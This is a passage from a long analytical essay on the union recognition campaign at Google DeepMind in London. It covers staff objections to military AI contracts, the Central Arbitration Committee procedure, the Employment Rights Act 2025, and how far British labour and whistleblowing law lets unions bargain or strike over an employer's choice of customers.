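The plan takes advantage of how hard it is to measure research. Most ideas fail anyway, so a manager can't easily tell a participant from somebody having a bad quarter. But this secrecy also weakens the pressure, because Google would have no reason to make concessions over a slowdown it had not noticed. If organisers announced the strike but kept the participants' names secret, managers might doubt that many people had joined, and the organisers might also find it hard to tell.

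Colleagues in California could also continue the work, unless they joined a research strike too. None is publicly known to have begun, though a well-run one would be hard to detect from outside.

### Who should decide on defence?

Many people would say that elected governments should make decisions about defence. About 1,000 well-paid employees in London, many of whom presumably can't vote in American elections, want to decide whether the US military may use a leading AI model. Hassabis made a similar point when he defended the 2025 revision in a TIME interview that Lovely quotes, concluding "I think we need to work with governments".

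A government's right to decide how to defend a country doesn't oblige any particular company to supply it. Turner made this point after a reader of *Why I left Google DeepMind* wrote that Google would be "Trump-antagonistic" if it refused. He replied that declining to provide a product to the military should not count as antagonism towards the government. The Pentagon could still buy from another company, and legislators could still write laws on military AI.

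Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) argues that the most consequential limits on military AI are being set in contract negotiations rather than in legislatures or international forums. Unelected executives represent the supplier in those negotiations. Dave Ward, the CWU's general secretary, told Truthout that AI developed "without any accountability over its direction or purpose" is bad for society as a whole. A union would provide only some of that accountability, since it answers to its members and not to the public.

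The democratic objection is quite strong against the demand to cut off an entire military, including its hospitals and cyber defences, but weak against the demand for moral refusal, because an employee who declines a project controls only their own labour.

The reader who had called refusal antagonistic thought companies might do better to sign such deals and then quietly obstruct them. Turner agreed that this can be a smart strategy, but he pointed out that Google had promised to adjust its safety systems for the military, and he doubted that any senior executive would push for obstruction. Secret obstruction also seems less democratic than open refusal, which lets a government find another supplier.

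### Would a refusal make any difference?

Gizmodo counted seven companies, including Google, that had joined the Pentagon's classified AI work by early May. Even if every large company refused, the Pentagon would still have the dozens of models with public parameters that it has already deployed, according to Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*.

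This is a good reason to doubt that a DeepMind union could do much to limit military AI as a whole. But it also undermines Google's main argument for selling to the Pentagon, because democracies would lose little security from a refusal by Google if other suppliers could easily replace Gemini. They would lose a lot only if Gemini were much better than the alternatives, and then a refusal would make a real difference to what the military can do. Google's defenders therefore can't fully maintain both that a refusal would achieve little and that it would greatly weaken democracies' security.

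Lovely replies that employees at rival companies have leverage too, and that one company's example can influence others. The ZNetwork essay argues that changes at DeepMind could affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both expanding in London. The evidence so far is mixed, since Anthropic's refusal inspired letters from employees at Google and OpenAI, but both companies still signed.

Some staff would object even if refusing changed nothing. Many people think it is wrong to take part in a killing, even if somebody else would do it anyway. That belief is enough to justify a right of moral refusal. It is a weaker basis for demanding that Google drop a customer, because the costs would also fall on colleagues and shareholders who don't share the objection.

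### Disagreement among staff

Google's staff do not all agree. In November a spokesperson said the company had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed", according to Bot Mutiny. Google has an interest in emphasising the opposition, and it didn't say how many employees were opposed. The unions haven't shown how many people support each demand either, and an employee could easily want a union for job security while approving of the Pentagon contract.

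A recognised union would bargain for all 1,200 staff. The employees Steinhorn interviewed hoped that more than half of the staff would vote and that most of those would vote yes. Just over 300 yes votes, about a quarter of the staff, would be enough to meet both hopes. The employees told her they had taken inspiration from a Serbian student movement with no visible leaders. Working this way protects organisers from retaliation, but it also makes it harder for sceptical colleagues to find out who wrote the demands and argue with them.

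The unions could deal with much of this by asking members to vote on each demand separately. The right of moral refusal would probably divide staff least, since people who want to do military work could continue. Ending the contracts would take that choice away from them, though Google's managers already make it for everyone, and employees who disagree get no vote.

### Trust and governance

DeepMind's leaders have often asked staff to trust them instead. The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch has argued in an essay that trust in a lab's culture cannot replace governance, and DeepMind's history supports his argument.

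Turner, writing in Transformer, quotes Hassabis as telling his biographer that he at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", that is, through arrangements that would work even if the people involved proved unreliable. He later decided to focus on building "real trust" with Google so that he would have a seat at the table when safety questions arose. Turner objects that Hassabis had that seat for every disputed contract, and Google signed them anyway.

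Trust also depends on particular people staying in their jobs, and staff who had relied on Hassabis or Dean now have to build trust with someone else.

Anthropic is the best evidence on the other side, because its leaders held to their limits under severe pressure. Readers of *Why I left Google DeepMind* disagreed about why. One credited the company's legal structure, which they said gives independent trustees the final say. Another replied that people can always find loopholes in such structures, and doubted that this one would have held largely on its own. If the second reader is right, the character of the people in charge mattered a great deal. That suggests formal rules need people willing to enforce them, but it doesn't refute Kirsch, who can accept that a good culture helps.

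The same readers argued about what Turner's failure implied. One thought it was a reason to be pessimistic about petitions and put more effort into enforceable laws. Another, who mentioned experience in law, replied that nothing in the common law lets a state sue a company for changing its mind. A union agreement wouldn't need a new law of that kind, but someone would have to notice a breach and act on it.

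## How has Google responded, and where does recognition stand?

Google refused to recognise the unions on 19 May 2026 but offered to negotiate through the conciliation service Acas. Those talks did not settle the matter, and the unions' claim went to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) in November. In early December staff were expecting a ballot, but neither a CAC decision nor a date for the vote was public. Under the current rules, the unions need only a simple majority of the votes cast.

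### The refusal and the Acas talks

DeepMind's leaders replied to Chadfield, the CWU officer who had written the unions' letter, on the last of the ten working days an employer has to answer. A Google spokesperson called the offer of talks "a standard next step" and said the company valued its "constructive and direct dialogue" with employees. Muvija M reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* that the offer opened a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend by agreement.

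The offer also gave Google time. If the company had refused without making an offer, or had ignored the letter, the unions could have applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) straight away. The offer may still have been sincere, since many recognition claims end in agreement. In the year to March 2026, unions and employers reached 19 voluntary agreements after a claim had gone to the CAC, while only 11 claims led to a ballot, according to the CAC's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

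The Communication Workers Union welcomed the talks and called them "an historic first". It said it was confident more workers would see the need for a union as discussions went on, and it expected a formal ballot "in the coming months". A delay could also have suited the union by giving it time to recruit.

The 20 working days ran out in mid-June, almost five months before the application to the CAC became public on 12 November. Neither side appears to have published an account of their discussions, so it is unclear whether they extended the talks or let the deadline pass.

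Anonymous union supporters told Steinhorn that management first tried to put people off by claiming that unions were not democratic. She writes that this argument "fell flat". The claim had some basis, since only CWU members had voted in May. But the obvious remedy was a vote of the whole staff, which Google could have agreed to through Acas at any point.

Steinhorn also describes management as "timid" and reluctant to push hard against the union, particularly after the bad publicity it received in October. This is the impression of people on one side, and it is somewhat at odds with Google's refusal to recognise the union and its dispute over what the union could bargain over. Still, organisers usually gain more from describing an aggressive employer than a timid one, so they had little reason to make it up. Google has said only that it listened to staff on both sides, which reveals almost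 nothing about the talks.

### Liguori's resignation

The October publicity came from Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who resigned over Google's military contracts. She had joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. Breese reports that she knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined and learned more about it while on maternity leave.

After returning in August 2025, Liguori wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask how a team devoted to "AI for good" could avoid talking about Nimbus. She asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then began posting news articles about the contract in internal channels. She says the company deleted posts containing the word "genocide" because its policies prohibited "aggressive language".

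Breese's outlet saw the letter, but the account of the deletions comes only from Liguori. An employer can reasonably want to keep arguments about a war from taking over a workplace, but here the war was part of the argument about the company's own business. If Google applied the policy as Liguori describes, staff could not share some of the reporting on a Google contract unless they left out a word that appeared in it.

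Liguori stopped working the day after news of the classified Pentagon agreement in April, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. In her resignation letter, quoted by Biddle, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea" in present-day society. By then her objections went well beyond the 2018 pledge, and she would presumably have opposed much of DeepMind's work even if Google had fully restored the pledge.

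When she left, the organisers lost an active supporter inside the company. But she could now speak publicly under her own name, which few of her former colleagues were willing to do. She used that freedom to publish her employment contract.

### The lifetime ban on criticism

The contract contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred her from expressing negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of her life. A duty of confidentiality covers only secret information, such as the terms of a secret contract. An engineer who writes that DeepMind should not sell AI to armies might break a non-disparagement clause even if she reveals nothing secret.

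Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different". She told Steinhorn that, from her own research, no other leading AI company had such a restrictive clause.

Current staff objected too. Futurism's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), citing a Washington Post report of 3 November, describes an internal discussion group in which dozens of employees took part. Some compared the clause to Orwell's *1984*. One employee argued that the public often learns about the harms of AI only because staff speak out.

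Google might not have been able to enforce the clause. British law overrides contract terms that stop workers from making protected whistleblowing disclosures, for example about a crime or a danger to health. An employee with evidence that Google had broken the law would have had some protection. But most of the arguments in this dispute are moral objections to lawful military contracts, which the law protects much less because they are opinions about the company rather than evidence of wrongdoing.

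Even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet, because few employees would want to challenge it in court against a company with Google's resources. One DeepMind employee said that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

Google gave way in stages. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported on 5 November that the company would ease the terms for new hires. This did not help people who had already signed. In the same week, according to Breese, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former staff who criticised the company. Steinhorn reports that by 1 December Google was considering amending existing contracts.

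Google could presumably withdraw its promise not to enforce the clause, as it withdrew the 2018 pledge. Amending the contracts would be much safer for staff.

As reported, the promise also covers only former employees. Current employees who want to argue publicly for or against a yes vote would still have to worry about the clause until Google changes their contracts. They have more freedom to organise privately. British law protects workers who join a union or support a recognition claim, and Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from the wider campaign, said Google would not see who had signed. But signing confidentially doesn't let an employee make the case to colleagues or the public, and outsiders still know this dispute mostly through anonymous quotations.

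Breese (2026), in *'Nice face of the devil'*, credits Liguori's resignation with Google's change of position, and Steinhorn also attributes it to her campaigning. Liguori clearly started the public argument, and Google changed its position within about two and a half weeks. But the internal protest and the Post's report came in between, so it is hard to say how much she achieved alone.

### Access for a third union

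On 2 November Google agreed to let Prospect, which is recruiting separately from the CWU and Unite, talk to its UK employees. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the union can contact employees in person and online and hold sessions about union membership at Google's offices, including King's Cross in London.

Access doesn't let Prospect negotiate for anyone. According to Stan, the union hopes to sign up enough members to seek recognition later, and wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI.

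A Google spokesperson told Kelly that the company had made the agreement "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation". Unions had gained a legal right of access on 30 October, three days earlier, and Stan notes that employers who keep refusing can face fines of up to £500,000. A fine of that size would be minor for Google, but a public fight over letting a union hold meetings would be awkward. Meta had signed a similar agreement with Prospect in September, before the law took effect.

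The spokesperson also said the agreement preserved the "respectful, direct dialogue our culture is built on". Google had used almost the same phrase when it refused recognition in May. "Direct" presumably means that managers talk to employees, or to the company's internal representative groups, without a union negotiating between them. The agreement with Prospect is compatible with that preference, so it doesn't suggest that Google has become more willing to bargain.

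Prospect's presence as another union could help or hurt the CWU and Unite. Some staff may learn about unions from Prospect and then support the DeepMind claim. Others may join Prospect instead, perhaps because they want better pay and have no strong views on the Pentagon. Prospect membership would not count towards the joint claim, although a Prospect member in the bargaining unit could still vote for recognition.

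If Google went further and recognised Prospect, the legal risk to the DeepMind claim would be more serious. The CAC generally can't accept a claim if the employer already has a recognition agreement with another union covering even one worker in the proposed unit. The Employment Rights Act 2025 created an exception for some agreements that an employer signs after receiving a recognition request, but only if the other union is not independent of the employer. Prospect is independent, so the exception would not apply. There is no sign that Google or Prospect plans to use a recognition agreement to block the DeepMind claim, and the access agreement alone can't block it.

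### How a claim goes through the CAC

The table sets out the main stages of the statutory procedure and the position of the DeepMind claim in early December 2026.

| Stage | What happens | The DeepMind claim |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The unions write to the employer, which has 10 working days to answer | The unions wrote on 5 May and Google refused on 19 May |
| Negotiation | If the employer offers talks, the two sides have 20 working days, or longer if they agree | Google offered talks through Acas |
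| Application | The CAC decides whether to accept the claim, which requires at least 10% of the proposed unit to be union members | The application became public on 12 November, and no decision is public |
| Bargaining unit | The two sides agree on which workers the claim covers, or the CAC decides | Estimates range from about 1,000 to 1,200 people |
| Ballot | Workers in the unit vote, unless the CAC recognises the unions without a ballot | Staff expect one |
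| Declaration | The CAC declares whether the unions have won recognition | Depends on the ballot |
| Method | The unions and employer agree on how they will bargain, or the CAC decides | Arises only if the unions win |

The two unions should have little difficulty meeting the membership test. In a unit of 1,200, they need 120 members between them, and roughly 300 people were trying to join the CWU in the spring of 2025.

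A union can win recognition without a ballot if more than half of the unit are members and certain other conditions are met. In 2025–26 the CAC recognised unions without a ballot in 16 cases and held a ballot in 11. At DeepMind the unions would need at least 601 members in a unit of 1,200. They probably don't have that many, since their supporters talk about winning a ballot.

The bargaining unit is a likely subject of dispute. Most unions and employers agree on it themselves, but the CAC had to decide it in 13 cases in 2025–26 and accepted the union's proposal in nine. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes a current example. UTAW is seeking recognition for UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. The two sides could not agree on whether the unit should include managers, so the CAC scheduled a hearing.

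DeepMind could have the same argument about managers, and a harder one about which roles to include. The unions' description of "product-focused roles" leaves room for disagreement over, for example, a safety researcher who doesn't work directly on Gemini but whose findings affect it. Google has not publicly said whom it would include.

### What the Employment Rights Act changed

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition much easier to win. Two of its changes took effect on 6 April 2026, a month before the unions wrote to Google.

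Until then, a union had to show the CAC at the start that a majority of the unit would probably support recognition. Unions usually did this by collecting signatures, as the campaign across Google UK did. A union now has to meet only the 10% membership test at that stage and can make its case to everyone else during the campaign.

Parliament also removed the rule that at least 40% of workers in the bargaining unit had to vote yes. The old law required a majority of the votes cast as well, so the 40% rule mattered most when turnout was low.

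The unions sent their request in May and applied in the autumn. Both changes should apply to the DeepMind claim, whichever of those dates determines the rules.

The CAC's annual report, written in June, lists further changes due later in 2026. One fixes the size of the bargaining unit on the day the CAC receives an application. Without this change, an employer could hire or transfer people into the unit during a claim and push union membership below 10%. DeepMind is a large and busy employer, so its headcount could change during a long claim even if nobody was trying to influence the result.

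Another change gives unions physical access to workers once the CAC accepts their application, instead of at the ballot stage. Either side can also complain about unfair practices from that point. At DeepMind, this could give organisers extra weeks to reach people who have never attended a union meeting, though it would also give Google longer to respond to the organisers.

These later changes probably apply too, because the official guide to the current procedure covers applications made since 30 October, and the unions' application became public less than two weeks later. The unions may have waited for the better rules, but there is no public evidence of that, and an extended negotiation would explain the delay equally well.

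### A ballot in a unit of 1,200

Suppose the bargaining unit has 1,200 people and 400 of them vote, 210 for recognition and 190 against. The unions win with 52.5% of the vote. Under the old law they would have lost, because they needed votes from 40% of the unit, or 480 people, and would have been 270 short.

The table shows how the same vote would look in a unit of 1,000, the smaller of the two figures that sources give.

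| | Unit of 1,200 | Unit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout with 400 votes | 33% | 40% |
| 210 yes votes as a share of the unit | 17.5% | 21% |
| Yes votes needed now | 201 | 201 |
| Yes votes needed under the old rule | 480 | 400 |

If 400 employees voted, the old rule would have required all of them to vote yes in a unit of 1,000, and even that would not have won recognition in a unit of 1,200. Not voting had almost the same effect as voting no, so an employer could hope to win by keeping interest low, but opponents now have to vote to defeat recognition.

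If just over half of the 1,200 vote, as Steinhorn's interviewees hope, the unions would now need only a bare majority of those votes. Under the old law, they would have needed about 80%.

The number of yes votes needed no longer depends on the size of the unit, but who is in the unit can still decide the result. For example, a unit of 1,000 might vote 210 to 190 in favour. If the CAC added 200 people in other roles, and 15 of them voted for and 45 against, the unions would lose by 235 to 225. Adding people could also turn a loss into a win, since staff outside product work may be at least as worried about military contracts.

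The new rule seems fairer to me, though there is a reasonable case for the old one. Recognition changes how the whole unit negotiates with its employer, and it seems odd for 210 people to decide that for 1,200. But everybody in the unit can vote, and British elections don't usually count people who stay at home as votes for the losing side. Under the new rule, people who care about the outcome have to vote, and neither side benefits from a low turnout.

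The unions would still have good reason to want more than a bare win. Google would have to accept recognition after a vote of 210 to 190, but it would know that more than four in five employees had not voted for the union. It could take a threat of industrial action less seriously and tell staff that most of them had not asked for a union. Google would find the same majority on a turnout of 90% much harder to dismiss.

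### When staff might vote

Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that DeepMind's London employees would be voting "soon". If the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) has to go through each stage, the vote could still be months away. In another claim this year, the civil service union PCS applied for recognition at the contractor OCS on 23 July and got a decision on 21 August, but only on whether the claim could proceed, according to the CAC's *Acceptance Decision* (2026). At the same pace, an application made on 12 November would reach that point around 11 December, so it isn't surprising that no decision was public at the start of the month.

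The next step is to settle the bargaining unit. After the two sides in the Wikimedia claim failed to agree on one, the CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. A similar dispute at DeepMind would almost certainly push the ballot into 2027. Google could shorten the timeline by accepting the unions' proposed unit or by agreeing to a vote outside the statutory process.

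Google could also recognise the unions voluntarily, before or after a ballot date is set. A company that expects to lose the ballot might prefer this, since it could then negotiate the terms of recognition instead of having the CAC impose them. Nothing Google has said publicly suggests it is considering this.

A union that loses a statutory ballot generally can't apply again for the same group of workers for three years. For staff who expect AI to weaken their bargaining position, a second attempt in 2030 might be too late.

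## Can a British union bargain over what AI is used for?

A British union can bargain over how an employer uses its AI, but only if the employer agrees to discuss it. If the CAC imposes recognition, Google will have to negotiate with the CWU and Unite over pay, hours and holidays, but can refuse to discuss anything else. Of the staff's demands, the right to refuse work on moral grounds fits British labour law best, because it concerns what an employee has to do at work, and the demand to cut off two military customers fits it worst.

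### Pay, hours and holidays

The unions knew about this limit from the beginning. Unite the Union's petition at Google UK did not ask for anything wider, and according to Google, neither did the May 2026 request.

The limit comes from Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, which governs compulsory recognition. Most of the Act uses a broad definition of collective bargaining, but Schedule A1 replaces it with "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays". The employer and the union can agree on other subjects, either before or after the CAC imposes recognition.

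Parliament chose the short list deliberately. The original bill used the broad definition, but the government replaced it with the short list in committee. The minister, Michael Wills, called the new list "a minimalist selection" in a speech quoted in Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). He expected both sides to find it restrictive and agree on something better. But Google has little incentive to widen the list, because the short one keeps its military contracts out of the talks.

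The words "relating to" give the unions a little room. The CAC made the airline Jet2 recognise its pilots' union, BALPA, in 2010. When BALPA later proposed a detailed system for rostering pilots, Jet2 refused to discuss most of it, arguing that the law covered only core terms. The High Court agreed with Jet2, but the Court of Appeal reversed its ruling in 2017. Lord Justice Underhill asked only whether each proposal related to pay, hours or holidays, while accepting that some links would be "too remote or indirect". Jet2 had to negotiate over when it published rosters, whether pilots got their days off at their home base, and a joint committee to monitor the arrangements.

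Google's military contracts would almost certainly be too remote. Pentagon money helps pay DeepMind's salaries, but so does revenue from every other sale, and a test that counted every source of revenue would exclude nothing. The unions would have a better argument about the consequences of refusing work. Underhill mentioned performance-related pay, which requires some kind of evaluation, as a reason bargaining can't be limited to simple numbers. A union could therefore propose that researchers shouldn't lose any bonus for declining a military project. That proposal is at least about pay, though Google might argue, perhaps successfully, that it is really about who does which work.

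Winning that argument would only give staff the right to negotiate. Underhill stressed that a duty to negotiate doesn't require an employer to agree, and that Jet2 could reject anything it thought would damage its business.

### What Google could agree to

Google can negotiate over more subjects than the law requires. Section 178 of the 1992 Act lists the subjects of collective agreements in general, including terms and conditions, dismissal, discipline, and "allocation of work or the duties of employment between workers". A right of moral refusal fits easily under allocation of work. Whistleblower protection and part of the demand about AI and jobs come under discipline and dismissal.

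The list doesn't include an employer's choice of customers or products. Google could still make promises about them, since companies can make contracts about almost anything, but a promise to cut off Israel could force it to break the Nimbus contract. If the staff's formal employer is a British subsidiary, it can't make promises on behalf of its American parent, so the unions would need a signature from whichever Google company sells to the Pentagon.

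### Would an agreement be binding?

British collective agreements usually aren't legally binding between the union and the employer. Under section 179, a court must presume that the two sides didn't intend a binding contract unless the agreement is in writing and states that they did. The two sides can also make one clause binding and leave the rest unenforceable. If an agreement restored the weapons pledge, one added sentence could therefore let the unions enforce it in court. But Google would have to accept that sentence, and it wasn't willing to keep the pledge even as a policy it could change at any time.

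A court might also struggle to provide a useful remedy. The unions would lose no money if Google sold targeting software to an army, so damages could be trivial. They would probably need an injunction to stop the sale, so they would have to find out about it beforehand.

Terms can also gain legal force by becoming part of each employee's own contract. The Supreme Court judges Sales and Rose (2024), in *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Public and Commercial Services Union*, explain that section 179 doesn't prevent this because it governs only the agreement between the union and the employer. An employee can enforce a term from that agreement if their contract incorporates it and both they and the employer intend it to bind them.

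That case concerned union subscriptions, which three government departments had agreed to deduct from members' pay but stopped deducting in 2014 and 2015. Employees sued for breach of contract and won, although it was unclear what they had lost, since their take-home pay had gone up, while the union had lost a great deal. At the Home Office, 43% of the members who paid this way had not switched to direct debit by the time the deductions ended.

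The union therefore sued too, under a law that lets outsiders enforce some contracts made for their benefit. It won in the Supreme Court, and Brodie (2025) suggests in *The demise of the voluntarist exclusion zone* that the decision may help unions in similar future cases. A DeepMind contract could likewise give the union a right to enforce a moral refusal clause, so individual engineers would not have to sue their employer alone. The contract would have to state this right explicitly, because such a clause mainly benefits the employee.

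Some promises are unsuitable for an individual contract. British Airways had agreed with its unions on minimum numbers of cabin crew, and in *Malone v British Airways* (2010) the Court of Appeal had to decide whether individual crew members could enforce them. Lady Justice Smith thought the consequences of allowing this would be "so serious as to be unthinkable", because a few people could stop a flight. She concluded that the promise was "binding only in honour", although breaking it could lead to industrial action.

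Individual employees probably couldn't enforce a promise to stop working for the Pentagon either, because a single engineer could then block a $200 million contract. A right of moral refusal is different because it covers only what one person has to do, and Google can give the task to somebody else. There might still be trouble if the only three people able to do a job all refused. But Underhill pointed out that the problem in *Malone* arose because the agreement didn't make clear whether individuals could enforce it, and Google and the unions could easily avoid that.

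### Testing each demand

The table applies these rules to the staff's demands, assuming that the CAC imposes recognition and Google agrees to no extra subjects.

| Demand | Must Google negotiate? | Could a promise bind Google in law? |
|---|---|---|
| End use by Israel and the US military | No | Only through an expressly binding agreement, and existing contracts could get in the way |
| Restore the weapons and surveillance pledge | No | Only through an expressly binding agreement |
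| Create an independent ethics body | No | Yes, if an expressly binding agreement sets out its powers |
| Right of moral refusal | No, except perhaps over its effects on pay | Yes, through each employee's contract |
| Stronger whistleblower protection | No | Yes, through each employee's contract, in addition to existing law |
| Negotiate over AI that affects jobs | Only where it affects pay, hours or holidays | Yes, but promises about individuals are easier to enforce than promises about total staffing |

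The Jet2 case only partly supports bargaining over the ethics body. The pilots could demand negotiations over a joint committee because the committee would monitor their hours. A body that reviewed defence contracts would have no such connection. If it instead heard appeals from employees who had refused an assignment, it would fall within section 178, and Google could treat it as an ordinary workplace procedure.

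Separate legislation helps with the demand about jobs. An employer that plans to make at least 20 people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must consult the recognised union at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if it plans 100 or more. The consultation must cover ways to avoid dismissals and reduce their number. But the unions would have no say over the software that made the jobs unnecessary.

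An anonymous employee wrote in ZNetwork that they hoped agreements at DeepMind would "help to shape a new legal framework" for employment. A voluntary agreement would not change the law for anyone else, but unions at other AI companies could copy its wording. A moral refusal clause would be much easier to copy than a promise about particular customers.

### Strikes over company policy

A strike usually breaks the strikers' contracts, so a union that organised one would normally be liable for the employer's losses. The law protects the union if it acts in a "trade dispute" and follows the rules on ballots and notice. Under section 244 of the 1992 Act, a trade dispute is one between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to the same subjects as in section 178. A strike over work allocation can therefore qualify, but one purely over Google's choice of customers can't.

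The courts considered a very similar problem in the 1970s, when a union at the BBC threatened to stop the Cup Final from reaching a satellite because people in apartheid South Africa would be able to watch it. The Court of Appeal found that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning described how it might have become one, in a passage quoted in a summary of *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*. The union could have asked for a contract clause, or at least an understanding, that its members need not take part in broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused or declined to negotiate, Denning thought, "that might be a trade dispute".

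The DeepMind unions could do almost the same by asking for a right of moral refusal and balloting for a strike if Google said no. This would be less safe today than when Denning suggested it, because Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute in 1982. In *Universe Tankships*, a House of Lords case about a union's boycott of a ship, Lord Cross also warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment by demanding a new contract term. A clause stating that Google will not supply the Pentagon looks like the kind of demand he meant. But a right of moral refusal would change what employees have to do, so it should survive his objection.

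A later case strengthens the position. A London comprehensive expelled a boy for violent and abusive behaviour, then had to take him back. Teachers refused to teach him, and when the head told them to, they voted for industrial action. The boy's lawyers argued that there was no trade dispute. According to The Independent, the law lords unanimously disagreed in 2003, because a dispute over what workers are obliged to do concerns their terms and conditions. Barnett (2003), in *House of Lords*, summarised the ruling as requiring a wide reading of "trade dispute", guided by the law's purpose.

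According to Thompsons Solicitors' *P v NASUWT (Court of Appeal, 9 May 2001)*, the Court of Appeal had earlier reasoned in the same case that it would be odd to protect a dispute about a classroom's physical state but not one about whom the teachers had to teach. An engineer whose manager orders her to adapt Gemini for choosing targets is in a similar position to those teachers, because she and her colleagues would be disputing an instruction about their own work. Someone who works on weather forecasting and objects to another department's contract would have a much weaker case.

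The main danger is that a judge decides the real dispute is political. In the early 1980s the telephone engineers' union opposed the government's decision to let a private company, Mercury, compete with British Telecom, arguing that its members feared for their jobs. According to Brightmine's *Mercury Communications Ltd v Scott-Garner*, the Court of Appeal examined the union's documents and letters and found that the union probably couldn't show that fear of redundancy, rather than opposition to government policy, had caused the dispute.

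A dispute with both political and workplace motives may still qualify as a trade dispute. When Westminster council planned to transfer staff to a private company, the court accepted that the dispute was predominantly about their terms and conditions, Law Gazette reports. Privatisation was politically contentious, but it would also have given the staff a new employer.

Google's lawyers could quote plenty of documents. The CWU's John Chadfield said DeepMind staff were connecting with "some of the most oppressed people" in the world, according to The New Arab's *UK-based Google AI workers launch union bid over use of tech*. The unions have also publicly demanded that Google stop supplying two militaries. If they asked for a moral refusal clause late, a judge who had read these statements might well conclude that the clause was a pretext. The unions would be safer if they made the clause central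 to their negotiations long before any ballot.

The targets and customers can be abroad. Section 244 allows a dispute about events outside the United Kingdom if its outcome is likely to affect the people taking action in one of the listed ways. A Pentagon contract could meet that condition if it changed a London engineer's duties, but not if it left her work as it was, however strongly she felt about it.

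The unions could strike over recognition with much less legal risk, because section 244 expressly lists it as a subject of a trade dispute. A strike to make Google recognise them would qualify even if many members mainly wanted recognition to oppose military contracts. A judge would still look at what the dispute was really about, though.

### The ballot, and research strikes

A lawful strike needs a formal ballot of the members the union intends to call out. This is separate from the recognition ballot, in which everyone in the bargaining unit can vote. A majority of those voting must support the strike, and since 2016 the law has also required a turnout of at least half the members entitled to vote. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for removing that turnout threshold, so whether it applies depends on when the unions hold a ballot. If they had 300 members and planned to call out all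 of them, at least 150 would have to vote under that threshold. If exactly 150 voted, 76 votes in favour would be enough.

The courts forgive some balloting mistakes. In the case about the expelled boy, the union failed to ballot two members who were entitled to vote, but the House of Lords held that this didn't invalidate the result, according to Law Gazette's *Law reports*. Employers still often challenge ballots in court, and even a temporary injunction can ruin a strike planned for a particular week.

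In law, a research strike would be industrial action short of a strike. The unions could lawfully organise one over a genuine trade dispute, but they would have to give Google notice, normally ten days. They therefore couldn't lawfully organise a secret slowdown, though they could organise an open one without naming the participants.

Staff who started a secret slowdown without the unions would avoid the notice rules but give up most of the protection. Deliberately withholding work to pressure an employer is probably a breach of contract, and employees dismissed while taking part in unofficial action generally can't claim unfair dismissal. Google would have to prove what they were doing, which might be difficult with research work but would be much easier with messages between the organisers.

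Staff who take part in an official, lawful strike have better protection. Simler (2024) notes in *Secretary of State for Business and Trade v Mercer* that employees dismissed for lawful strike action have some remedies. The Supreme Court found in that case that the law gave strikers too little protection against punishments short of dismissal, such as suspension. The 2025 Act contains provisions to close that gap. Google could still withhold strikers' pay during the strike.

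### What an employee can do without a union

A former DeepMind engineer is already testing individuals' rights. According to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), the engineer used internal forums, emails and flyers to question Google's work for the Israeli military. The engineer also helped organise the petition that several hundred colleagues signed against the 2025 revision. This is the second account of the petition, after the ZNetwork essay's, and it comes from a group that supports one of the organisers.

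Google dismissed the engineer after meetings with human resources and further flyers and posters. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* dates the dismissal to September 2025, and Foxglove dates it to October. The engineer has brought an employment tribunal claim for unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and mistreatment for whistleblowing. Google told Computer Weekly that the account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that it would not dismiss anybody for sharing opinions in line with company policies. No ruling appears to be public.

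Foxglove is campaigning for the engineer, so its account is one side of a contested case. If Google dismissed the engineer for how the flyers were distributed, or for something neither side has disclosed, the claim could fail without establishing anything about military AI.

#### Whistleblowing

British law protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include crimes, dangers to health and safety, and breaches of legal obligations. The wrongdoing can take place abroad and can involve foreign law. Workers who are mistaken keep their protection if their belief was reasonable, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007).

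But the law distinguishes between illegal conduct and conduct that is only immoral. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a worker who relies on a breach of a legal obligation needs more than a belief that something is wrong. A breach of guidance, for example, may be wrong without being unlawful. An employee who had reported a breach of the 2018 pledge would therefore have needed to connect it to a legal duty, such as a duty not to mislead investors.

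The former DeepMind engineer relies on the international legal obligation to prevent genocide. Google can argue that this obligation falls on states. A reasonable belief may be enough even if the engineer loses that argument. But a tribunal would want to know what information the flyers and emails contained, and a factual account of what Google sold to the Israeli defence ministry would help the claim more than a slogan would.

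Whistleblowing law also doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. An employee who revealed classified details of the Pentagon's work to a newspaper could lose protection even if the details were shocking.

#### Belief

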